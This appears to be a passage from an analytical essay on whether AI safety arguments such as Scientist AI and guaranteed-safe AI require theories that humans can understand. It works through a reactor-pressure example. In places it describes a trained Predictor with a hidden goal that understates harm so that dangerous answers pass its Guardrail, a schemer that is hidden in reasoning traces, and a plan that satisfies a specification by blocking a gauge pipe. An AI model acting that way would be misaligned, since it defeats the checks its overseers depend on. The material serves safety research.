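| | Quantum equations | Chemical theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to state the theory | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Bits for the data, with unlimited computing | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Bits for the data, with limited computing | 9,000 | 5,500 |
| Total with unlimited computing | 6,000 | 8,500 |
| Total with limited computing | 10,000 | 8,500 |

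The quantum equations beat the chemical theory by 2,500 bits when computing is unlimited, but the chemical theory wins by 1,500 bits when computing is limited, even though it takes three times as many bits to state. The limit on computing outweighs the preference for brevity and so favors the theory that most people would rather use.

This partly answers the objection from cellular automata. A theory gets no credit for predictions that the network can't derive from it, so an eight-bit rule that takes too long to run has no advantage over treating the distant cells as coin tosses. But the penalty can only rule out theories that take too much computation to use. There may be no equally informative theory that takes less, so the replacement may predict less.

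The penalty can also favour some kinds of redundancy. If a lemma saves the network enough work to improve its estimates, the improvement can outweigh the bits the lemma adds, as it can for an additional mechanism. It is unclear how often this would happen, because the network does most of its computing during training and then answers each question quickly. A useful shortcut learned in training would be stored in the network's weights, so writing it into the theory would not improve the estimates further. The theory's text could therefore omit the shortcuts that the network uses most.

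A more basic difficulty is that different computations are easy for networks and for people. Suppose a mechanism multiplies each of 1,000 measurements by its own weight and adds up the results. A network does this in a tiny fraction of a second. A person with a calculator, taking ten seconds over each measurement, would need nearly three hours and probably still wouldn't know why the total was high. Writing down the weights takes 8,000 bits at eight bits each, but with a large set of data, using them could easily shorten the description of the data by more than that.

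Chemistry is an encouraging example partly because chemists developed it within the limits of what people could calculate and remember. A system that can do far more arithmetic might settle on approximations somewhere between quantum physics and chemistry, detailed enough to improve its predictions but too detailed for anyone to apply by hand. Bengio and colleagues do not argue that the network's limits resemble a human reader's.

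Those limits also change as developers give Scientist AI more computing power, and one of its main attractions is that this should make its answers more accurate. In the table, the quantum equations take 9,000 bits to account for the data when computing is limited. If a more powerful network brought that below 7,500, the equations would overtake the chemical theory. The pressure towards theories like chemistry would therefore weaken as the system improved, but the people reading its theories would be no better at calculating.

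### Readable rules and unreadable answers

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that being able to read a theory is different from being able to follow the answers derived from it. Their example is the board game Go. Its world model is a page of code containing nine rules, but calculating the best move exactly is infeasible, and playing at a human level or better takes a comparatively large neural network such as AlphaGo.

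They use the example of Go to argue that Scientist AI could learn from less real-world data. A system needs only enough data to identify the rules, and can then train its network on games it generates itself. They think this combination of a simple world model and much harder inference occurs quite generally. If so, there will also generally be a gap between what people can read and what the system can do. Someone who has read the page of rules knows which moves are legal and how the game is scored, but can't tell why the network gives Black a 70% chance of winning from a certain position.

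Go players explain positions to each other using concepts such as a group being "alive", which means the opponent can never capture it. These concepts follow from the rules but aren't stated in them. A preference for short theories removes this kind of redundancy, and players needed centuries of experience to find the useful concepts.

Bengio and colleagues expect the network's quick and often more precise answers to remain uninterpretable. They compare the network to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges how a real stream will behave by fast approximations that are hard to put into words. They hope users can overcome this by questioning the system and receiving gradually more detailed explanations. This is a design goal, and they don't report testing it on anyone.

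Averaging over theories adds to the difficulty. Suppose only two theories are plausible. One has 60% of the weight and gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm, and the other has 40% of the weight and gives it a 50% chance. The average probability of harm is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.6%. A reader can see that nearly all the risk comes from the second theory and can examine it. With millions of theories, nobody could do this. The network also approximates the average without calculating the separate terms, so there may be no list of contributions to inspect.

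Some theories may not be readable. In fields where people have no good theory and can only fit the data with machine learning, the world model could specify the parameters of a specialised predictor. Bengio and colleagues call this a last resort, because such a "theory" would not be compact and would rank below any shorter one that fitted the data equally well.

But the system would first have to find the shorter theory. Bengio and colleagues compare searching for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and they accept that the system may miss some. They propose giving it every existing scientific theory as a candidate, so that it at least considers those. This might improve readability more than the prior does, because people wrote those theories for other people. It would help least in fields that have no such theories.

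Researchers have also tried these training methods only on narrow theories that are short enough for a fairly small network to generate. Nobody has yet seen a large world model of this kind.

### Names that only look understood

Most of what makes the pavement model easy to read is its vocabulary. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that this gives a false impression of causal models in general. The calculations don't use the meaning of "rain" or "sprinkler". Someone could replace the labels with random strings, or with labels about a completely different subject, and leave the mathematics as it was:

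| Pavement | Sleep | No labels |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Season | X1 |
| Sprinkler | Room temperature | X2 |
| Rain | Exercise | X3 |
| Wet pavement | Quality of sleep | X4 |
| Slippery pavement | Productivity the next day | X5 |

With only the last column, a reader can still see that X2 and X3 affect X4, but can't tell what the theory is about. Wentworth thinks interpretability consists of connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. Neural network researchers try to do this when they look for a neuron that reliably responds to trees. Causal models present the same problem, because someone still has to check that a variable labelled "tree" tracks trees. Wentworth adds that people can at least easily tell when they don't understand a neural network, whereas they may wrongly think they understand a variable because its label is a familiar word.

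Description length can't reveal such a mistake. Suppose the data record only the season and the state of the pavement, so that rain and sprinkler are both hidden causes. Swapping the two names throughout the theory doesn't change its length, because both names occur equally often, and it doesn't change the probability of the data. The two versions therefore have equal weight, although one would lead a reader to turn off the sprinkler to stop the rain.

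The prior can even favour the worse name. Suppose a hidden variable tracks any water that falls on the street from above, which is nearly always rain but occasionally comes from a fire hose. "Water from above" has 12 more characters than "rain". If the name appears twice, the accurate version adds 192 bits to the theory's length, without improving its predictions if names play no part in them. A reader who sees "rain" and wants to know what a fire hose would do to the pavement may wrongly conclude that the theory doesn't cover the case. A codebook of familiar terms might make this worse, because reusing an existing word would take fewer bits than defining a new one. And if any string can serve as a name, the shortest names are single letters, which slowed down the developers looking for mistakes in code.

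Several people who commented on Wentworth's post thought it went too far. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the number of unlabelled parts still matters. If a causal or probabilistic model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the first is obviously easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the first may still be easier in some sense, but people can't really interpret either. Byrnes would have preferred a title saying that systems built on logic or probability can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

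According to this reply, brevity helps somewhat, because a prior that favours short theories also favours theories with fewer parts to identify. The number of parts depends on the subject. Another commenter on Wentworth's post expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as neural networks. The commenter thought they would need far fewer only when people already understand a process well enough to constrain the model, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are too noisy to support a more detailed model.

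Others defended the value of structure, arguing that it would be a great advance to discover that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on a large causal model, even if researchers couldn't interpret the causal model itself. People who build a causal model directly have that advantage from the start. This seems right, and it applies to Scientist AI's world model. But its answers come from an inference machine that is still an ordinary neural network, so the advantage doesn't extend to them.

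One commenter pointed to large models that people understand collectively, such as the Unity game engine and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. They are too complicated for any one person to understand, but they are useful and their parts make sense. However, people designed those parts and named them for what they do, and the commenter accepted that writing such programs automatically was still at an early stage. Scientist AI would have to learn its theories, so the engineers would not know in advance what each variable stood for.

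The best reply on behalf of Scientist AI is that its variables are statements in natural language, not arbitrary symbols, and that the system treats the truth of a statement as a possible cause of people asserting it. The variable "it rained in Paris on Tuesday", for example, should help to explain weather reports, rain gauge readings and complaints about the weather. A theory that swapped rain with sprinklers would predict these badly, so it would get less weight even if it were just as short. A successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires that the evidence as a whole, and not just the wording, anchor what a statement means.

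This protection is strongest for statements that people often make and can check. It is weaker when "rain" is used as a name for all water from above, because rain and water from above differ only on the rare days when someone uses a fire hose. It is weakest for hidden causes that no one has written about, since there are no reports for the name to explain. A theory that goes beyond existing science is likely to contain such causes, and the system will have to describe them in words that people already use for something else.

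## Which property a safety argument needs

A safety argument may need a theory to have one or more of five properties: the theory predicts well, a computer can check claims about it, people or machines can get answers from it with a practical amount of effort, its terms refer to what they seem to refer to, and a person can follow the parts that matter for the decision at hand. Some arguments need only accurate prediction, which a theory can provide even if it gives its hidden causes misleading names. Others need a proof that a computer can check, or an engineer who can read the theory and notice what is missing from it.

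### One theory of pressure, written twice

Suppose gas enters a reactor at a chemical plant through a feed valve and leaves through a vent. A fully open valve adds half a bar of pressure each minute, and the vent removes a tenth of whatever pressure there is. The reactor must stay below 5.5 bar. The tersest version of this theory is a recurrence, a rule that calculates the next minute's value from the present one:

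```
x=.9*x+.5*u
```

An annotated causal model makes the same predictions as long as the vent is clear:

```
pressure: reading of gauge P1, in bar above atmospheric
feed: opening of the gas valve, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open)
gas_in = 0.5 * feed (bar added per minute)
gas_out = 0.1 * pressure (bar lost per minute through the vent)
next pressure = pressure + gas_in - gas_out
assumption: the vent is clear; if it is blocked, gas_out = 0
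```

The second version is 30 times as long as the first. At eight bits per character, a simplicity prior over written texts would give it 1/2²⁵⁶⁰ of the first version's weight.

Brevity helps most with prediction. The recurrence has only two adjustable numbers, so it can fit little of the noise in a day's readings. This advantage holds only under conditions like those in the data. If the vent has never been blocked, the readings give no reason to include the last line of the annotated model.

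A computer can check a safety claim from either version. If the pressure starts at or below 5 bar, it can be at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 bar a minute later. The same step applies to every later minute, so the pressure never reaches 5.5 bar. A short theory leaves less text to formalise, but this proof is easy because the rule is simple to reason about. Antihydra's rule is also very short, but nobody has proved that the machine runs forever.

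A short description doesn't make questions about a system easy to answer either. With the valve fully open, the gap between the pressure and 5 bar shrinks by a tenth each minute, so an operator can work out on a calculator that a reactor at 3 bar will pass 4.5 bar in the 14th minute. The rule `x=3.9*x*(1-x)` is only two characters longer than the pressure rule, but its values are chaotic, so an error of a thousandth in the starting value makes a forecast 20 steps ahead useless.

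Nothing in the recurrence indicates that `x` is a pressure. The same 11 characters could describe a savings account whose owner pays in up to £500 a month and spends a tenth of the balance. An engineer can check the first line of the annotated model against the gauge at the plant. The annotated model is also easier to follow because it separates the vent from the feed, while the recurrence merges the vent into the number 0.9. Preferring short descriptions favours theories with few parts, but here it also favours omitting the words that identify those parts.

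### A bound that doesn't require anyone to understand the theory

The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI made human understanding a core safety requirement. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues give a more formal safety argument that depends much less on human understanding. The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the honest posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed prior and a fixed set of data.

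Before the system releases an answer, its Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event, compared with withholding it. (Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would make at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

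The main worry is that training might produce a Predictor with a hidden goal, which would give falsely low estimates of harm so that the Guardrail lets dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than an agreed amount, compared with never answering. Their theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

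$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell and C_bad both depend on sorting all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the honest posterior. Before training, random initialisation makes some Predictors more likely than others, and some share of each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest such share in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

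After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times its original share, and so at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad times R_shell either. This bound holds at every step of training, however training moves Predictors between bands.

This theorem does not require anyone to understand a theory of the world. The proof needs a finite C_bad that holds for every band at every step, and training must not produce any set of Predictors that had no chance of arising at the start. The bound is reassuring only if the product of the two numbers is also small. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because their training signal never rewards a Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. They also assume that nobody has slanted the prior or the data to produce a harmful outcome. To check these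 conditions, an auditor would have to understand the training procedure, but not what the Predictor had learned about, say, chemistry.

People do have to understand some other parts of the system. Designers choose the harmful event and describe it in words, such as "the reactor bursts". They also set the thresholds and write the rules for releasing answers, which must be explicit and open to audit. And they have to show that a Predictor that exactly matched the honest posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail. Checking answers one at a time doesn't show this. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a burst by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000.

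Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result. With enough compute, the Predictor's answers should approach the honest posterior, and if that posterior is safe behind the Guardrail, the trained system becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't require anyone to understand a theory either, but it doesn't protect against a Predictor that is dangerous partway through training.

### How far the bound reaches

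Nobody has calculated R_shell or C_bad for a real system. To show why R_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental health chatbot that harms its users gradually. The Guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

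The researchers stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure is a poor guide to the size of R_shell because one misconception can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that took "the vent is clear" to mean "the vent valve is open" would overlook every vent clogged with residue, at every plant it supervised. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic misreading counts as dangerous, so R_shell already includes it. That keeps the theorem correct, but someone still has to show that such misreadings are rare. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. This search could refute a claim that R_shell is small but couldn't confirm it.

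The theorem also measures danger by the honest posterior's estimate of harm, not the actual harm. Suppose none of the data mention blocked vents, so the posterior gives them almost no probability. A Predictor that ignores blocked vents then agrees with the posterior and doesn't count as dangerous, even if reactors burst as a result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also lists misuse, one-off honest mistakes and more capable agents built on top of the Predictor as outside the argument's scope.

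Withholding an answer must also be safe. If an operator asks whether to open a second vent while the pressure is rising, silence may be the worst response. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis or a safe default action.

### Where compression and readable statements still matter

The formal definition of the prior no longer favours short descriptions, and requires only that every causal model have a probability above zero and that the sources of randomness be independent. But in their remarks on the definition, Bengio and colleagues give a prior biased towards short descriptions as an example, and they later describe one that favours shorter models exponentially. They want the prior to be neutral about which outcomes are desirable, and a bit count is neutral in that sense, but they don't argue here that favouring short descriptions makes theories readable.

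Compression matters more to the argument that the Predictor will be accurate. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, facts about the world will be central to how the most probable causal models explain what people say. For example, rain in Paris explains many separate reports of it.

Suppose 20 people and instruments each report whether the pressure was above 4 bar at noon. Each is right 95% of the time, high and low pressures are equally common, and today one report is wrong. Coding the reports separately takes 20 bits. A theory with a variable for whether the actual pressure was above 4 bar needs 1 bit for that variable and about 6 for the reports. The saving recurs every day, so the total soon exceeds the number of bits needed to state how the reports depend on the pressure.

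This is a good reason to expect the theory to contain a variable like the pressure, but that variable may not be the pressure itself. If all 20 reports come from people reading gauge P1, a variable for what the gauge shows explains them better than one for the pressure inside the reactor. The two differ only when the gauge is faulty. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden meaning which departs from the ordinary one requires extra bits, and that it must explain more to justify them. Here the gauge reading would explain enough to do so. To separate the two meanings, the data would have to include evidence that doesn't depend on the gauge, such as a reading from a second instrument or the noise of a relief valve.

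The theorem's proof doesn't use this assumption about facts, but the theorem's practical value depends on whether "the reactor bursts" means the same thing to the Predictor as to the designers. Bengio and colleagues say that their safety guarantees rely on enough training data for the Predictor to learn what statements mean, and they propose testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. When asked in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* which part of the research might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) named drift in the meaning of hidden variables. Bengio had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't "completely rule out" that it would.

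That talk's title refers to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a system to report what it knows instead of what a person would say. Bengio's partial answer is to name every hidden variable with a readable sentence, so that users can ask about it directly. A second component, the Explainer, proposes sentences relevant to a question, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities, which feed into the final answer. The system can return these sentences as an explanation trace. For the reactor, a trace might consist of "the feed valve is fully open", "the pressure is 4.9 bar" and "the vent is blocked", with the last assigned a probability of 2%. An operator who sees a 2% risk of a burst then knows to inspect the vent.

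Bengio and colleagues expect that if a system's reasoning relied on a hidden schemer, and the system could put this into words, the schemer would show up in some of the traces, where an auditor could find it. This is the only part of the safety case where reading the system's theories matters, and the auditor needs to understand only a few sentences at a time, not a whole theory. However, a person or another program has to choose which of a huge number of traces to read. The researchers admit that knowledge the network can't express in sentences may never appear. They argue that their theorem covers this remaining danger, because a network that steered its answers would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way.

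The design therefore requires readable names more than readable mechanisms. Its variables must be complete statements, such as "gauge P1 reads at least 5 bar at noon on 3 March", rather than bare symbols such as `x`. But the rule that connects them can be any program. LawZero describes the Predictor as a "queryable" network of theories, some as simple as Newton's laws and others more complicated. A user who can question a theory may never need to read it.

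### Guaranteed-safe AI and who must understand what

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming in both cases that the world model is right. For the reactor, the pressure theory is the world model, "stay below 5.5 bar" is the specification, and the AI system might be a controller that sets the feed valve.

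Nobody has to understand the controller, which can be an inscrutable neural network as long as its behavior passes the verifier's checks. Nobody has to read the proof either. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and the top level requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. But they add that level 9, a reliable limit on the probability of failure, is enough when the proof is formal, because people can rely on the program that checks it. People do need to understand that program, which can be a few hundred lines long.

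The world model is different, because a proof's conclusion is only as reliable as its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues say the model "ideally should be interpretable and understandable" so that people can trust it. Their scale for world models starts at level 0, with no model, and level 1 is a black-box simulator. At level 2, a machine learns the causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. At level 4, a proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires a proof that the specification holds in every possible world. Such a proof could show that the controller never sends the valve a setting above 1, but not that the reactor stays intact.

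Specifications also range from those with learned components that no one can interpret, used for concepts that are hard to define, to those made of parts that AI writes and people audit. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a convenient substitute for the real aim can fail once a powerful system optimises for it. For example, if the specification limits the reading on gauge P1 instead of the pressure in the reactor, a plan could satisfy it by blocking the pipe to the gauge.

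| What the argument relies on | Is the recurrence enough? | Is the annotated model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (2026): the bound on dangerous Predictors | Yes, with statements in place of `x` and `u` | Yes |
| Scientist AI (2026): people auditing explanation traces | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed-safe AI: a machine-checked proof | Yes | Yes, once formalised |
| Guaranteed-safe AI: experts auditing the world model | No, unless someone supplies the meanings | Yes |
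| Scientist AI (2025): people understanding the system's reasons | No | Yes |

A world model can include a bound on its own error. Suppose the chance that the reactor departs from its model is at most one in a million in any minute. By a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, a controller with a proof of safety will then keep the reactor safe for a year (525,600 minutes) with a probability of at least 0.999999⁵²⁵⁶⁰⁰, or about 59%. If the chance is at most one in a billion a minute, that minimum rises to about 99.95%. The proof is the same in both cases, so the remaining risk depends entirely on how accurate the model is.

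### The British programme in 2026

Dalrymple originally directed the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its aims were to show that powerful AI could work in business and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what the AI does.

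Both plans have changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann says that general-purpose AI improved faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme cancelled its work on specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal proofs. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

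According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million and has dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems. Existing physical-systems projects will run to their scheduled end. Ammann still lists industrial process control as a possible later application, but the programme is unlikely to show soon whether people can write and audit a good enough world model for a real chemical plant. Software is itself a formal object, and the world model can be fairly small, consisting mainly of assumptions about inputs and what an attacker can do.

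The change of direction has made human understanding more important in one respect. Ammann argues that as AI takes over writing proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit carefully. One part of the programme therefore develops ways to show auditors hidden assumptions, borderline cases and examples where a specification gives the wrong result. If this works, a small team should be able to oversee a much larger group of AI agents by reading only the parts where the team's judgment matters.

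### What a proof checker will accept

The strongest argument for requiring comprehension is that a checker can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This is why people still have to read the definitions in Axiom's October 2026 Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The reactor example shows how serious such a mistake could be.

Suppose the plate on the reactor gives its limit as 5.5 bar of absolute pressure, which includes the roughly 1 bar exerted by the atmosphere. The theory uses pressure above atmospheric, so the limit should be entered as 4.5. If it is entered as 5.5, the checker still confirms that the pressure stays below the limit, but the reactor can run at 5 bar above atmospheric, half a bar over its real limit. An engineer who reads "in bar above atmospheric" might notice the mismatch, but someone who has only the recurrence and the proof could not,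 because neither contains any units.

The proof can just as easily miss a hazard. It is valid for the recurrence, but the recurrence assumes that the vent works. If the vent blocks at 5 bar with the valve fully open, the pressure reaches 5.5 bar within a minute. The annotated model has a separate line for the loss of gas through the vent, so a reader can ask what would stop that loss. Chemical engineers already do much the same in a hazard and operability study, where they go through a plant section by section and ask what would happen with no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. This kind of review would be hard if the loss appeared only as the number 0.9.

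An engineer could understand every line of the annotated model and still not think of a side reaction that produces extra gas, so comprehension doesn't guarantee that a missing hazard will be found. But checking against the model cannot reveal a hazard that the model leaves out. Such a hazard has to be discovered through new data or by someone who compares the theory with what they know about the plant.

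### What it costs to insist on comprehension

The strongest objection to requiring comprehension is that it may exclude the most accurate theories, and inaccurate theories cause accidents too. Suppose a neural network monitors vibrations in the pipes and gives ten minutes' warning of 95 blockages out of 100, while the best theory that engineers can follow gives warning of 60. Rejecting the network because nobody can explain it would leave 35 more blockages without warning.

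Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may sometimes be a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, especially in models of human behaviour. They suggest avoiding part of it by predicting less. A world model can list everything an operator might do, without predicting which action the operator will take, and the verifier can check every case. The reactor proof already works this way, since it relies only on the fact that the valve setting can't exceed 1 and needs no theory of how operators choose it. A theory can therefore be too vague to forecast the pressure but still accurate enough to prove that it stays below a limit.

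This works only if the list still allows a proof. If the operator might also shut the vent, no proof is possible without a further assumption, such as that the vent is locked, and someone has to judge whether that assumption is true. A very conservative world model could also lead the verifier to reject safe controllers.

Monitoring offers some protection against hazards that nobody has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing a world model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. At 3 bar with the valve fully open, the recurrence predicts 3.2 bar a minute later, but with a blocked vent the gauge would show 3.5. An automatic system could then shut the feed with four minutes to spare, even if no one had considered blocked vents. At 5 bar, the first sign of the blockage would come only when the pressure reached its limit.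 A plant that relies on monitoring instead of understanding therefore has to run further below its limits.

The plant could also let the network that monitors pipe sounds shut off the feed, but not raise a limit or overrule the readable theory. The network's mistakes would then reduce production without making the plant less safe. The plant would keep the 35 extra warnings, and engineers could still understand every reason for judging it safe to continue. This doesn't help when stopping is also dangerous, as it would be for a reactor that explodes if its cooling stops. A wrong prediction could then cause harm whether it led engineers to stop or to continue, and they would have to decide how far to trust a prediction that they can test but whose reasoning they can't follow.
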